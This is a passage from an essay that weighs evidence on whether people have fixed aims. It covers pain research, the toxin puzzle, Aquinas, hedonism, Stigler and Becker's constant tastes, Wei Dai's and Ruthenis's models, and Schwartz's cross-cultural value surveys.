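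There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. The nearest recent result is in *Shared and distinct neural pathways of aversive and appetitive pain-related learning* (2026). Li, Busch and colleagues kept 68 people in moderate pain by heating skin treated with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and sometimes raised or lowered the temperature. On a scale from −50 (very pleasant) to +50 (very unpleasant), people rated the moderate heat 5, the hotter stimulus 31 and the cooler one −30. Moderate pain was therefore close to neutral when both better and worse outcomes were possible. Leknes and colleagues had predicted that their effect would shrink if all three temperatures appeared in one session, as it should if people adapt to the range of outcomes in each setting. The new result fits that prediction, but the methods are too different to confirm it.

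Another experiment seems to conflict with that result. In *Negative expectations interfere with the analgesic effect of safety cues on pain*, expecting intense pain made moderate pain feel worse, and a reassuring cue helped less if it followed a threatening one. The comparison is different, because Leknes and colleagues never tested people who expected moderate heat all along. Still, this experiment suggests that a threat followed by good news doesn't reliably make pain easier to bear.

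Even if the 2013 result is correct, it doesn't show that the volunteers wanted pain. The context changed whether moderate heat felt like bad luck or good luck, so their ratings of it went from negative to positive. But their ranking of the three temperatures could have stayed the same throughout, with warmth best and intense heat worst. Their relief at getting moderate heat makes sense only if they still wanted to avoid the intense heat.

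### Pain that people choose

People also seek out pain when nothing worse is threatening them. We can find out what they want from it by imagining that we offer them a pill that removes only the unpleasantness.

The blog Conscious Entities discusses an argument by the philosopher Fink that the burn of a hot chilli is painful but not unpleasant, at least in the mouth of someone who eats chillies regularly. The same burn is unpleasant to a beginner, and to anyone who gets chilli in their eyes. The blog suggests that the burn might be too mild to bother people who are used to it. Either way, the sensation has stopped being unpleasant to regular eaters, or they have come to enjoy it, so they haven't learned to want something unpleasant.

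Endurance sport is different because the pain often stays unpleasant. A marathon runner who would take the pill at the thirtieth kilometre accepts the unpleasantness to finish. Another runner might refuse the pill because finishing would mean less to them if it hadn't hurt. Even this runner wants the unpleasantness as part of an achievement, and would probably see no point in the same pain at home.

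It is hard to tell from people's behaviour which of these attitudes they have. A runner who keeps going, for example, may mind the pain as much as one who stops. In *The Limits of Cognitive Reappraisal*, people interpreted the pain of a resistance exercise as either helpful or harmful. The interpretation changed how good or bad the pain felt, but not how long they kept going. In *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional-Motivational and Sensory-Discriminative Pain Responses*, Flury, Löffler and colleagues (2025) paid people for pressing a key in time to avoid painful heat. People became faster and more successful at avoiding the heat, but didn't rate it as any more unpleasant afterwards.

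A religious penitent would refuse the pill. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* argues that pain can serve as redemption, or show bravery, only because it is unpleasant. So the penitent, unlike the first runner, wants the unpleasantness itself, but as a means to redemption. The penitent would have no reason to continue if convinced that God had already forgiven them or did not care whether they suffered.

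Masochism is harder to classify. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, considers the possibility that a masochist's pain is unpleasant but is a means to something else they want. The pain might instead be like the burn of chilli, a strong sensation that the person enjoys in the right setting. These explanations could apply to different people, or to the same person on different occasions, and neither requires anyone to want unpleasantness for its own sake.

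Guilt provides a better counterexample. Suppose a man has killed a child while driving drunk and thinks he deserves to suffer for it, though he doesn't expect his suffering to help the child's family, improve his character or earn forgiveness. Someone could reply that he wants the comfort of having atoned, which is a version of the thesis that all desire is for pleasure. But he might sincerely refuse that comfort too, and it isn't clear why we should disbelieve him.

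Suppose a man says he wants to suffer because he deserves it. If we take him at his word, people can want to suffer for its own sake, or at least because they deserve it rather than for anything it leads to. However, his suffering punishes him only because he still minds it. If he came to enjoy it, he would no longer think he was getting what he deserved. He wants the suffering to stop, but he has a stronger desire for it to continue.

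### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In 1928, Schilder and Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects, and who never pulled her arm away with any force. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could still tell sharp objects from dull ones all over her body. Her condition, pain asymbolia, results from brain damage and has only about 30 reported cases.

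Patients with asymbolia say that they feel pain, often intense pain, but that it doesn't distress them. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, examined six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, writes that these patients failed to withdraw from painful stimuli, ignored threatening gestures, and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Five also ignored verbal threats.

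Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek thought that their pain lacks the part that makes normal pain unpleasant. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. Klein's view explains why they also ignore threats such as a raised fist, which doesn't hurt and so wouldn't be ignored because of a defect in pain alone. But a question raised in *The Philosophers' Magazine* is why they say their pain doesn't bother them if it is still unpleasant.

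Others doubt that these patients feel pain at all. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find the arguments for this view fairly weak, but think the dispute can't end until researchers agree on how to classify the condition.

The evidence for asymbolia is thin, given how much philosophers discuss it. The 1928 patient had a language disorder, so it is hard to know how well she understood questions about her pain. Feinstein and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage. Their own patient, Roger, had lost 90% of his insula to a viral infection, along with nearly all of two other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. When he put his hand in water at 0 °C, he pulled it out after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In three of four trials, his ratings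 reached the top of the scale.

Roger's case is strong evidence that people can mind pain without most of the insula. It doesn't show that the patients with asymbolia minded theirs, since their injuries were different and often extended into neighbouring areas. Some independent evidence also suggests that people can feel pain without being distressed by it. Gerrans describes people whose chronic pain was treated with lobotomy, an operation that disconnects part of the frontal lobes. They said that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, although they still flinched, sometimes more than usual. The reverse may also happen. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) describes a 57-year-old man who, after a stroke, had the unpleasant feeling of pain without the normal sensation.

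None of these patients wanted to suffer. They either felt no unpleasantness or no longer cared about it. But their cases are evidence against the idea that nothing could remove a person's aversion to pain. The aversion depends on particular parts of the brain, and damage or surgery can apparently remove it while leaving much of the sensation. If Klein is right, the cases also show that a person can have an unpleasant pain and not want it to stop, though on Grahek's view nothing unpleasant remains for these patients to care about.

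### Deciding to want something

When people say that they can't want their own misery, they may mean that they have tried to imagine wanting it and failed. This is a poor test of whether the wish to avoid misery is fixed, because people can't adopt most desires at will, even the kinds that change over time. People can't simply decide to enjoy a food they hate, but many adults enjoy foods that disgusted them as children.

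*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a similar limit on intentions. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfectly reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will have the money by ten the next morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

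At midnight, you know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't affect it. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this, you can't sincerely intend to drink. You also can't form the intention now while planning to change your mind later, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink.

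Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but an intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself, much as a belief has to rest on evidence. You would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars, so if the billionaire paid you for drinking the toxin instead, you would form the intention at once. An intention you can't produce on demand can still be very easy to change by changing the reasons for the act.

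Suppose the billionaire offers a million dollars for wanting to suffer for its own sake. The money would make this desire useful to have, but it wouldn't make suffering more attractive. The offer would probably fail, but so would the same offer for wanting to eat a plate of cold liver for its own sake. We should expect people to fail to acquire a desire on demand, whether or not they could develop it in some other way.

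The parallel isn't exact, because desires depend less on reasons than intentions do. People come to like chillies by eating them until the burn stops being unpleasant, which changes their desires without reasons, as the hypnotist does, but more slowly. Likings can also change without a person noticing. Discover describes research by Andreatta in which people saw coloured shapes, some of them just after a burst of pain. They thought of the shapes that followed pain as bad, but their reflexes showed that they had learned to associate them with relief.

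*So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* notes that the toxin puzzle only works if the person isn't a masochist who enjoys suffering for its own sake. A masochist would have a reason to drink the toxin, and so could easily win the million dollars offered for intending to drink it. This suggests that our present attitude to being ill stops the rest of us from doing the same. The puzzle doesn't show whether that attitude could change.

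### Is it true by definition?

A masochist who enjoys suffering sounds like a contradiction to some people, and on one definition it is. If people suffer only when they want their experience not to be happening, then everyone who suffers wants it to stop. This is true at every age and in every culture, but only because of how suffering is defined. Patients with asymbolia and people who enjoy chillies are not exceptions, because on this definition they aren't suffering.

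The definition covers only what people want while they are suffering. It doesn't guarantee that they will care about suffering next year, or that they will choose to avoid it when they can. It also allows the guilty driver to want his suffering to stop but want more strongly for it to continue.

Noe-Steinmüller and colleagues define suffering without mentioning a desire for it to end, so whether people want to avoid it is a factual question. The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that people with undamaged brains want unpleasant experiences to end when nothing else is at stake. The runners and the penitent don't contradict this, because for them something else is at stake. The stronger claim, that nobody wants to suffer except as a means to something else, is probably false if people like the guilty driver exist.

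Even the modest version is less specific than AlphaZero's fixed rule for what counts as a win, because the wish not to suffer doesn't determine what a person will suffer from. That can change with practice, with what else might have happened, and with what the person thinks the pain is for. Two people who are equally unable to want their own misery might still differ in whether being alone or being in company makes them miserable.

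## Theories that put one fixed aim behind changing behaviour

People suffer from different things, so a shared wish not to suffer can lead them into very different lives. Several thinkers have extended this idea to everything people want. They propose that each person has one constant aim and changes only how they pursue it.

One way to assess these theories is to ask what behaviour each would rule out. The theory that everyone always wants money, for example, would be contradicted by someone who turned down a large sum and got nothing in return. If no choice could contradict a theory, its aim may be constant only because nobody has said what would count as a change in it.

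### Everyone wants happiness

In *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, from the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people generally call the highest good a happy life but disagree about what such a life contains. Most people name something obvious, such as pleasure, wealth or a good reputation, while the wise give a different answer.

Thomas Aquinas turned this observation into a theory in the thirteenth century. In *Man's Ultimate End*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he separates the concept of an ultimate end from the thing in which a person looks for it. The concept is a person's own complete good, which everyone wants. But some people look for it in riches and others in pleasure, much as everyone enjoys sweetness but some prefer wine and others honey. Aquinas thinks even sinners want their complete good and are only mistaken about where to find it.

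Aquinas argues mainly from chains of ends. Someone might save money to buy a house, and want the house so they can start a family. If they stopped wanting a family, they would lose their reason to buy the house or save for it. Aquinas concludes that a chain with no last end could never attract anyone, so every deliberate act must have an ultimate end. In notes on the text, *Treatise on Beatitude*, the translator Alfred Freddoso remarks that this seems to establish only that each act has an ultimate end, and different acts could still have different ones.

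Aquinas therefore argues separately that nobody can have two ultimate ends at once. An ultimate end has to leave nothing further to be desired, so if a man wants both riches and virtue, neither can be his complete good. However, Aquinas allows several goods to make up one complete good together. He says that philosophers who proposed four (pleasure, tranquillity, natural blessings and virtue) meant all four together. Counted this way, a person with four unrelated aims has one aim with four parts.

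In a later article, *Whether every man desires happiness?*, Aquinas says that to desire happiness is simply "to desire that one's will be satisfied". By this definition, no deliberate choice could show that someone lacked this aim. Someone bent on revenge and someone trying to forgive both want their will to be satisfied, and so does the guilty driver who wants to suffer for what he did, if suffering is what he wants most. A person doesn't have to be thinking about happiness when they act, just as a traveller doesn't think about the destination at every step.

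The LessWrong contributor ihatenumbersinusernames7 similarly suggests that minds have only one ground-level value, a vague desire for "the good". Health, love and even the avoidance of misery would then be means to that end. The contributor admits having no proof. If "the good" means whatever a mind wants, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help predict what anyone will do.

Aquinas also makes a more specific claim, that only the vision of God would leave a person with nothing more to want. If so, wealth can't completely satisfy anyone. The claim would be hard to test, because Aquinas thinks nobody reaches perfect happiness in this life. It also concerns what would satisfy people rather than what they seek, and he acknowledges that many seek something else.

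### Pleasure as the aim

Psychological hedonism is more specific about the shared aim, holding that people ultimately want only to gain pleasure and avoid pain for themselves. Only their beliefs about how to do so change. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls this view inferential hedonism, because it implies that a person who wants a friend to recover has inferred that the friend's recovery will please them. Its main attraction is that it explains many other desires. Garson says it is hard to see why anyone would want power or wealth unless they expected to enjoy having it.

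Joseph Butler objected in his sermons of 1726 that people often feel pleasure because they got something they already wanted. For example, a mother is pleased that her daughter has passed an exam because she already wanted her to pass. If she hadn't cared, the news would have given her no pleasure, so the pleasure can't be what she wanted in the first place.

Butler is probably right about cases like this, but not every pleasure depends on an earlier desire. Sugar pleases a baby who has never tasted it. The mother's concern for her daughter might have grown out of earlier pleasures, such as holding her when she was a baby. Butler's objection therefore shows how people could want things other than pleasure, but it doesn't show that those desires developed independently of pleasure.

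The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made an evolutionary case against hedonism in their book *Unto Others* (1998). Most arguments from evolution try to show that altruism is unlikely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Sober and Wilson compare two ways natural selection could have made parents look after their children. Altruistic parents want their children to do well for the children's own sake. Hedonistic parents want only their own pleasure, but have evolved to enjoy caring for their children.

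Sober and Wilson argue that evolution could have produced an altruistic design about as easily as a hedonistic one, since both work through beliefs and desires. Neither should use more energy, because wanting someone else to eat takes no more calories than wanting to eat. But the hedonistic design also depends on the belief that childcare is pleasant, and a hedonistic parent who lost that belief would stop caring for the child.

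If each part of a parent's motivation works 99% of the time, an altruistic parent who notices that a child needs help will respond 99% of the time, because they only have to want to help. A hedonistic parent must also believe that helping will feel good, which reduces the figure to about 98%. These numbers are invented, but even small differences in child survival can matter over many generations.

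Armin Schulz (2011) reports in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* that the philosopher Stephen Stich finds only one of Sober and Wilson's four evolutionary arguments even initially plausible. Stich suggests that the belief that childcare is pleasant might be too deeply rooted for any evidence to remove, in which case hedonistic parents would be just as reliable as altruistic ones. Garson answers that the belief might still fail to develop, for example because of a genetic mutation. That seems right, but it makes the advantage of altruism smaller and harder to estimate.

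Another critic notices a tension in Sober and Wilson's position. They also hold that psychological evidence can't refute hedonism, because a hedonistic explanation will always be available. If so, hedonistic parents could behave exactly like altruistic ones, and natural selection would favour neither. Their evolutionary argument works only if hedonism rules out some behaviour.

A thought experiment shows what that behaviour might be. A woman must press one of two buttons. The first saves her son's life but makes her believe for the rest of her life that he died. The second lets him die but makes her always believe that he is well. She won't remember choosing. If she knows all this and cares only about her own pleasure and pain, she should press the second button. Many parents would surely press the first. A hedonist could say they are avoiding a moment of guilt, but that moment would have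 to outweigh decades of grief.

### Pleasure as what keeps aims alive

Garson rejects inferential hedonism and defends what he calls reinforcement hedonism. On this view, people can want anything for its own sake, including another person's welfare, but a ground-level desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure. The mother may want her daughter to pass simply because it would be good for her daughter. If neither her daughter's successes nor the thought of them ever gave her pleasure, she would eventually stop caring.

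Garson finds support in experiments by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. A rat drank sugar water, and a few hours later Dickinson made it nauseous. At the next chance, the rat still went for the sugar water, but tasting it now caused immediate nausea, and the rat quickly stopped wanting it. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and pain keep an animal's goals in line with its body's needs. In this case, the rat's goal was sugar water, and the nausea changed how much the rat wanted it.

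This is close to the idea in shard theory that reward shapes what people value without being the thing they value, though reward in that theory may not be the same as pleasure. Garson accepts that reinforcement hedonism would be false if dopamine turned out to cause both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, and pleasure itself did no strengthening. Shard theory could still be true in that case.

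Addiction might provide evidence that people can want something without expecting pleasure from it. Berridge suggests that drugs can make the brain's system for wanting more sensitive, so that addicts keep wanting a drug long after they stop enjoying it much. Some patients with Parkinson's disease also seem to want more of their medication, L-DOPA, without greatly enjoying it. Garson replies that nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it at all.

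His theory can also handle such cases because he counts the pleasure of imagining something as well as the pleasure of getting it. This is how he explains a monk's lifelong desire for sex, or a desire for revenge in someone who knows that revenge would be disappointing. People enjoy daydreams, so this is plausible. But unless researchers can detect that pleasure separately from the desire, they could say that any lasting desire must be pleasant to think about.

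### The same tastes at different prices

Economists usually take people's tastes as given and leave others to explain them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The title means that there is no disputing about tastes. On their reading, this is because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

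People obviously buy different things, so Stigler and Becker distinguish what people buy from what they ultimately want. They treat a household as a small factory. It combines goods from the market with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as the appreciation of music:

$$U = U(Z_1, \dots, Z_m), \qquad Z_i = f_i(\text{goods, time, skill, other inputs})$$

Each $Z_i$ is a commodity, and $U$ is the household's satisfaction with its combination of commodities. The function $U$ represents tastes and stays the same, while the cost of producing each commodity changes. For example, a household can't buy music appreciation in a shop, but producing it still has a cost, because time spent listening could have been spent earning wages.

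They use this to explain why people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall had treated this as a change of taste. Stigler and Becker say that the listener has become more skilled, so each hour produces more appreciation. The cost of one unit is

$$\pi = \frac{w}{MP} - A$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage and $MP$ is the extra appreciation from one more hour of listening. $A$ is the value of the time that today's listening will save in future by making the listener more skilled.

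Leaving $A$ aside, suppose someone earns 20 an hour. At first, an hour of listening gives them one unit of appreciation, so each unit costs 20. With practice, an hour gives them two units, so each costs 10. Because appreciation is now cheaper, they will want more of it even though their tastes haven't changed.

They won't necessarily spend more time listening, because they now need only half as long to get the same amount. That depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount people want responds to its price. For someone who started with 10 hours a week, the results might be:

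| Elasticity | Units of appreciation per week | Hours of listening per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gain in skill | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1 |

Listening time rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

Stigler and Becker think heroin works in the opposite way. Each use makes later doses less effective, so euphoria becomes more expensive. If the amount of heroin needed for a given high doubles and the elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5, the user will have about 29% less euphoria but take about 41% more heroin. An observer might think the user's taste for heroin had grown.

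This implies that a tax would reduce the use of harmful addictive goods only slightly, because demand for them is inelastic, but would greatly reduce the use of beneficial ones. Researchers can test this prediction by first measuring in other ways how people respond to prices.

There is also some evidence that musical skill affects what people listen to. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of the arts, cites an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while others listened selectively to popular music. This fits Stigler and Becker's theory, but perhaps people with broad musical tastes are more likely to take up an instrument.

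The theory becomes harder to test when skill and knowledge are difficult to measure. For example, Stigler and Becker deny that advertising changes tastes. In their account, an advertisement that persuades someone that a $100 scarf provides four units of prestige instead of two lowers the cost of prestige from $50 to $25 a unit. They allow this knowledge to be "real or fancied", so a researcher could explain almost any new liking by supposing that the person now believes they get more from it.

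Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains fashion as a way to produce social distinction. When other people buy new clothes, you lose some of your distinction and have to spend more to recover it. If so, fashions should mostly affect visible things that don't last very long, such as coats but not car pistons. This prediction is useful, but it could hold even if some people wanted distinction more than others.

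The journal's editor complained in a letter about the draft that the sections on addiction, habits and fads didn't seem to produce any refutable hypotheses. That seems too harsh about addiction, given the prediction about taxes. But Stigler and Becker partly agree with the criticism. In their conclusion they call their hypothesis trivial, because economists who follow it only have to apply ordinary economic logic as widely as possible, but also a demanding challenge, because they can't give up on difficult problems by blaming tastes.

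People often care less about something merely because it lies in the future, as in the choices between $500 and $505 that Pope and Turner struggled to explain. Stigler and Becker say this shouldn't happen if tastes are constant, as their theory holds. Differences in trust or convenience might explain the pattern, since money in the hand is certain. If it remained after researchers removed those differences, it would be good evidence against constant tastes. Stigler and Becker also admit that they can't say why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

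### A hidden part with lasting ends

Stigler and Becker leave open what people's constant tastes are for. The computer engineer Wei Dai is more specific in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), a toy model meant to test proposals for working out what people really want. The model divides a person into a "master", which represents the unconscious mind, and a "slave", which represents the conscious mind. The master has four permanent aims: health, sex, status and power. The slave controls what the person does, and it wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has made it want.

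The hidden part can reward or punish the conscious part with pleasure and pain. It can also directly change what the conscious part wants for its own sake. For example, it might create an obsession with number theory because mathematics looks like a good route to status. If politics later looks more promising, the mathematician might suddenly feel that number theory is a waste of time, without knowing why.

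The model explains some puzzling behaviour. Many people want pleasure but would refuse a wire that stimulated their brain's reward system, which makes sense if the hidden part has made them averse to it because it would bring no status. The model also explains how mathematicians can honestly say that they love mathematics for its own sake, and how people who seek power for altruistic reasons can be sincere and still lose interest in helping others once their power is secure.

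In the discussion below the essay, a critic raises a strong objection. If the hidden part used pain for its own ends, it should switch pain off whenever pain didn't serve them, and then torture wouldn't hurt. But pain seems to follow a much more rigid rule. The critic also doubts that a desire for status would produce so many mathematicians, because few of them gain much status from mathematics. People might instead generally tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, which would have helped them learn skills as different as digging and hunting whales.

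Someone replied that Isaac Newton gained much status from mathematics, and others pointed out that he had no children. Wei Dai's list of the hidden part's aims includes sex and status but not children, so Newton's childlessness does not contradict it. Some readers took the hidden part to be evolution itself, but Wei Dai answered that it was part of the person's mind, and that its ends stay constant while its strategies change.

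The model predicts that no one's interests will keep damaging all four ends long after the hidden part has had time to respond. It also predicts that many mathematicians would sincerely lose interest in mathematics if it lost its prestige. Both predictions depend on what counts as status. One reader reported no longer enjoying computer games because they brought no real-world status. When someone remarked that LessWrong didn't either, the reply was that it brings "a different kind of status". If the admiration of any small group counts as status, almost any hobby fits the model.

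### A planner that serves the shards

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, began with two beliefs that seemed incompatible. One was that human values are messy and unstable, so people at fifty don't want all the same things they wanted at twenty. The other was that people of every age and culture pursue roughly the same thing, which has something to do with flourishing.

Ruthenis reconciles them by adding a planner to shard theory. The shards, the learned influences on choice, can appear, weaken and conflict. The planner looks for plans that satisfy them as fully as possible. It might be separate from the shards, or it might be a group of shards that specialise in planning. One can write its aim as choosing the plan $p$ with the highest total

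$$\sum_i w_i\, s_i(p)$$

where $s_i(p)$ is how well the plan satisfies shard $i$ and $w_i$ is that shard's strength. In Dietrich and List's model, the way a person weighs their reasons stays the same. Here even the weights can change, and only the instruction to satisfy the shards is permanent.

The best argument for a planner is that people can change their behaviour faster than new shards could grow. Someone who has always given money to their local community might read about utilitarianism and decide to send it abroad. A shard for utilitarianism would be too new to outweigh one that had been growing since childhood. Ruthenis concludes that the person must be able to reason out a new policy and then follow it.

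Ruthenis argues that the planner's aim stays the same even in religious conversion, which seems like a clear case of a person's values changing. When someone loses their faith, the shards connected to their idea of God stop affecting their choices. In Ruthenis's view, people who leave a religion and people who join one are both looking for a more satisfying life, and those who leave may look for spiritual fulfilment elsewhere.

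This leads to a prediction if we know something about the person's shards beforehand. Suppose one woman went to church mainly because she loved singing with her friends, and another mainly because she feared hell. If both lose their faith, the first should look for another choir, while the second should feel no need for a replacement. But if we infer their shards only after seeing what they do, either outcome will fit.

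Ruthenis also imagines someone trapped in a totalitarian state. The captive works out what values the authorities want to see, and displays those instead of their own. Suppose that, for this captive, staying alive has a weight of 8, honesty 3 and the safety of a daughter 10:

| Order from the guards | Obey | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the official creed | 8 (alive) | 3 (honest) | Obey |
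| Falsely denounce the daughter | 8 (alive) | 13 (honest, daughter safe) | Refuse |

The captive seems to have adopted the state's values and then suddenly abandoned them, although none of the weights has changed. The theory suggests that a captive whose shards are unchanged will drop the state's creed soon after release. If the captive still recites it at home ten years later, Ruthenis could say that years of rewards for reciting it had built a new shard.

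The refusal also has two possible explanations. In the table, the planner considers the daughter and decides to refuse. Ruthenis instead describes such cases as a very strong value breaking through the act the planner was keeping up. Ruthenis also says the planner is sometimes overruled or not engaged at all, so a person doing something their shards oppose overall isn't evidence against the theory either.

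Even a complete list of someone's shards might not be enough to predict what they will do. Ruthenis points out that a person who is terrified of spiders might treat the fear as a reflex to get rid of and see a therapist, or treat it as a real dislike to respect and move somewhere with fewer spiders. Either way, the person would be trying to satisfy their shards, but with a different idea of what that meant. Ruthenis regards this as an unsolved problem.

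Ruthenis thinks we can be about as certain of the planner's aim as of our own existence, because removing it would damage the structure of the mind. But the aim may be this hard to remove because it describes how a mind reaches decisions more than what the mind wants. It is close to the desire Aquinas describes, that one's will be satisfied, though Ruthenis also proposes a mechanism for it.

### One choice, several explanations

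Suppose a well-paid surgeon leaves her hospital to treat strangers in a war zone without pay. Each theory can explain this, so the useful comparison is between the further findings that would count against them:

| Theory | Explanation | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | She looks for happiness in service | None, if she chose deliberately |
| Inferential hedonism | She expects to feel better | She expected to feel worse and wanted to help anyway |
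| Reinforcement hedonism | Helping, or the thought of it, has given her pleasure | Her desire lasted for years without either kind of pleasure |
| Stigler and Becker | Helping has become cheaper for her, or her income has changed | Her costs, income, skills and beliefs were all the same as before |
| Wei Dai | Her unconscious mind expects status or power | She went in secret and never gained any |
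| Ruthenis | The plan best satisfies her shards | Her shards, measured beforehand, opposed it overall |

Aquinas's aim is purely formal. It is whatever would satisfy a person, so it stays the same even when everything they care about changes. Pleasure and status are concrete aims, because we can say what they are without first asking what a particular person wants. A theory with a fixed concrete aim can be wrong. The guilty driver is already a problem for inferential hedonism, and the pain of torture is a problem for Wei Dai's theory. Defenders can avoid such problems by broadening what "pleasure" or "status" means, but then the aim becomes nearly as formal as Aquinas's.

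Stigler and Becker's theory and Ruthenis's are somewhere in between. They have empirical content if researchers measure the changing part, such as skills or shards, before seeing the choice, but lose most of it if researchers infer that part from the choice itself.

Defenders of a formal aim can reply that it was never meant to predict particular choices. *Aquinas on human happiness and the natural desire for God* describes a person's overriding goal as "an organising principle to our actions". Someone who assumes the surgeon has such a goal will ask how her new work fits with the rest of her life, and may find that she has been trying to be useful since medical school. Stigler and Becker defend the assumption of constant tastes in a similar way. An economist who makes it keeps searching, "often long and frustratingly", for a change in prices or incomes that explains a change in behaviour,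 instead of attributing it to a change in taste and looking no further.

This is a good defence of a method, and the search may well find something. But finding the surgeon's wish to be useful, for example, would support only that explanation, not the claim that everyone has one fixed aim. People can also look for connections between someone's choices without assuming that they all serve the same end.

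A formal theory can rule out some behaviour if it requires a person's choices to be consistent. For example, if people always had a single ranking of what would satisfy them, Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants wouldn't have asked a higher price for the bets they had turned down than for the ones they had chosen. The theory could still be true if the ranking changed between choosing and pricing, but then the ranking wouldn't have stayed fixed even for that short time.

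We also learn little about whether people could agree from knowing that they share a formal aim. Two sisters who each want to inherit the family house have the same aim in Aquinas's sense, since each wants her own will to be satisfied, but they could still end up in court over the house.

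## Which values are shared across families and cultures

Researchers have to ask about particular goals to find out whether a teacher in Ghana and a teacher in Japan want the same things, because knowing that everyone wants their own will to be satisfied doesn't tell us this. Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires built around ten basic values, which Schwartz derived from three requirements he thinks people face everywhere: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival of their groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people who act on every impulse are hard to work with and can break up a group.

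| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion |
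| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

The table lists the values in the order of Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values, so the last value, universalism, is also next to the first, self-direction. Someone who seeks success at work, for example, will often gain status too, but may have little time for a friend who needs help. Schwartz describes two main oppositions. The self-interested values of power and achievement conflict with universalism and benevolence, which serve others. Self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition, because new experiences often disrupt established order.

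To test this, researchers correlate people's ratings and draw a map on which two values are close together if the same people tend to rate both highly. Schwartz reports evidence for the predicted circle in samples from 67 nations. He also asked researchers in 18 countries to add local values that the survey might have missed, and the added values all fit into the existing ten.

A newer version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch gave 53,472 people a questionnaire based on this theory (*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*). Their answers gave reliable scores for 15 of these values in nearly every group, and for another two in most of them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that a Chinese version measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 people (*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, 2025). The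 circle is a continuum, so the number of values depends partly on how finely researchers divide it.

The circle recurs across countries, but it only describes which values go together. Two countries could have the same circle even if most people in one put tradition first and most in the other put excitement first. Human nature may also explain less of the circle than it seems to. Someone who spends an evening working can't spend it with friends, whatever their genes are, so even creatures with very different drives might face some of the same conflicts.

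### How the questionnaires work

Schwartz's original survey lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, such as "equality" (equal opportunity for all). People rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance).

Some people give high ratings to everything. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of their answers, as Schwartz advises. Suppose one woman rates security 6 and averages 5 overall, while another rates it 5 and averages 3. Their corrected scores are 1 and 2, so security is a higher priority for the second woman, although she rated it lower. The corrected scores can't show whether one person cares more about everything than another does.

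Many people, especially those with little schooling, are not used to rating abstract ideas on a numerical scale, so later questionnaires use short portraits of people instead. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* describes a version with 57 portraits, each describing a person's goals. Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 to 6.

### A similar ranking in most countries

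The average ranking of the values is also fairly similar around the world. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, studied 63 nations using three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54 nations.

| Value | Rank among adults | Rank among teachers | Rank among students |
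|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 2 (tied) | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 2 (tied) | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
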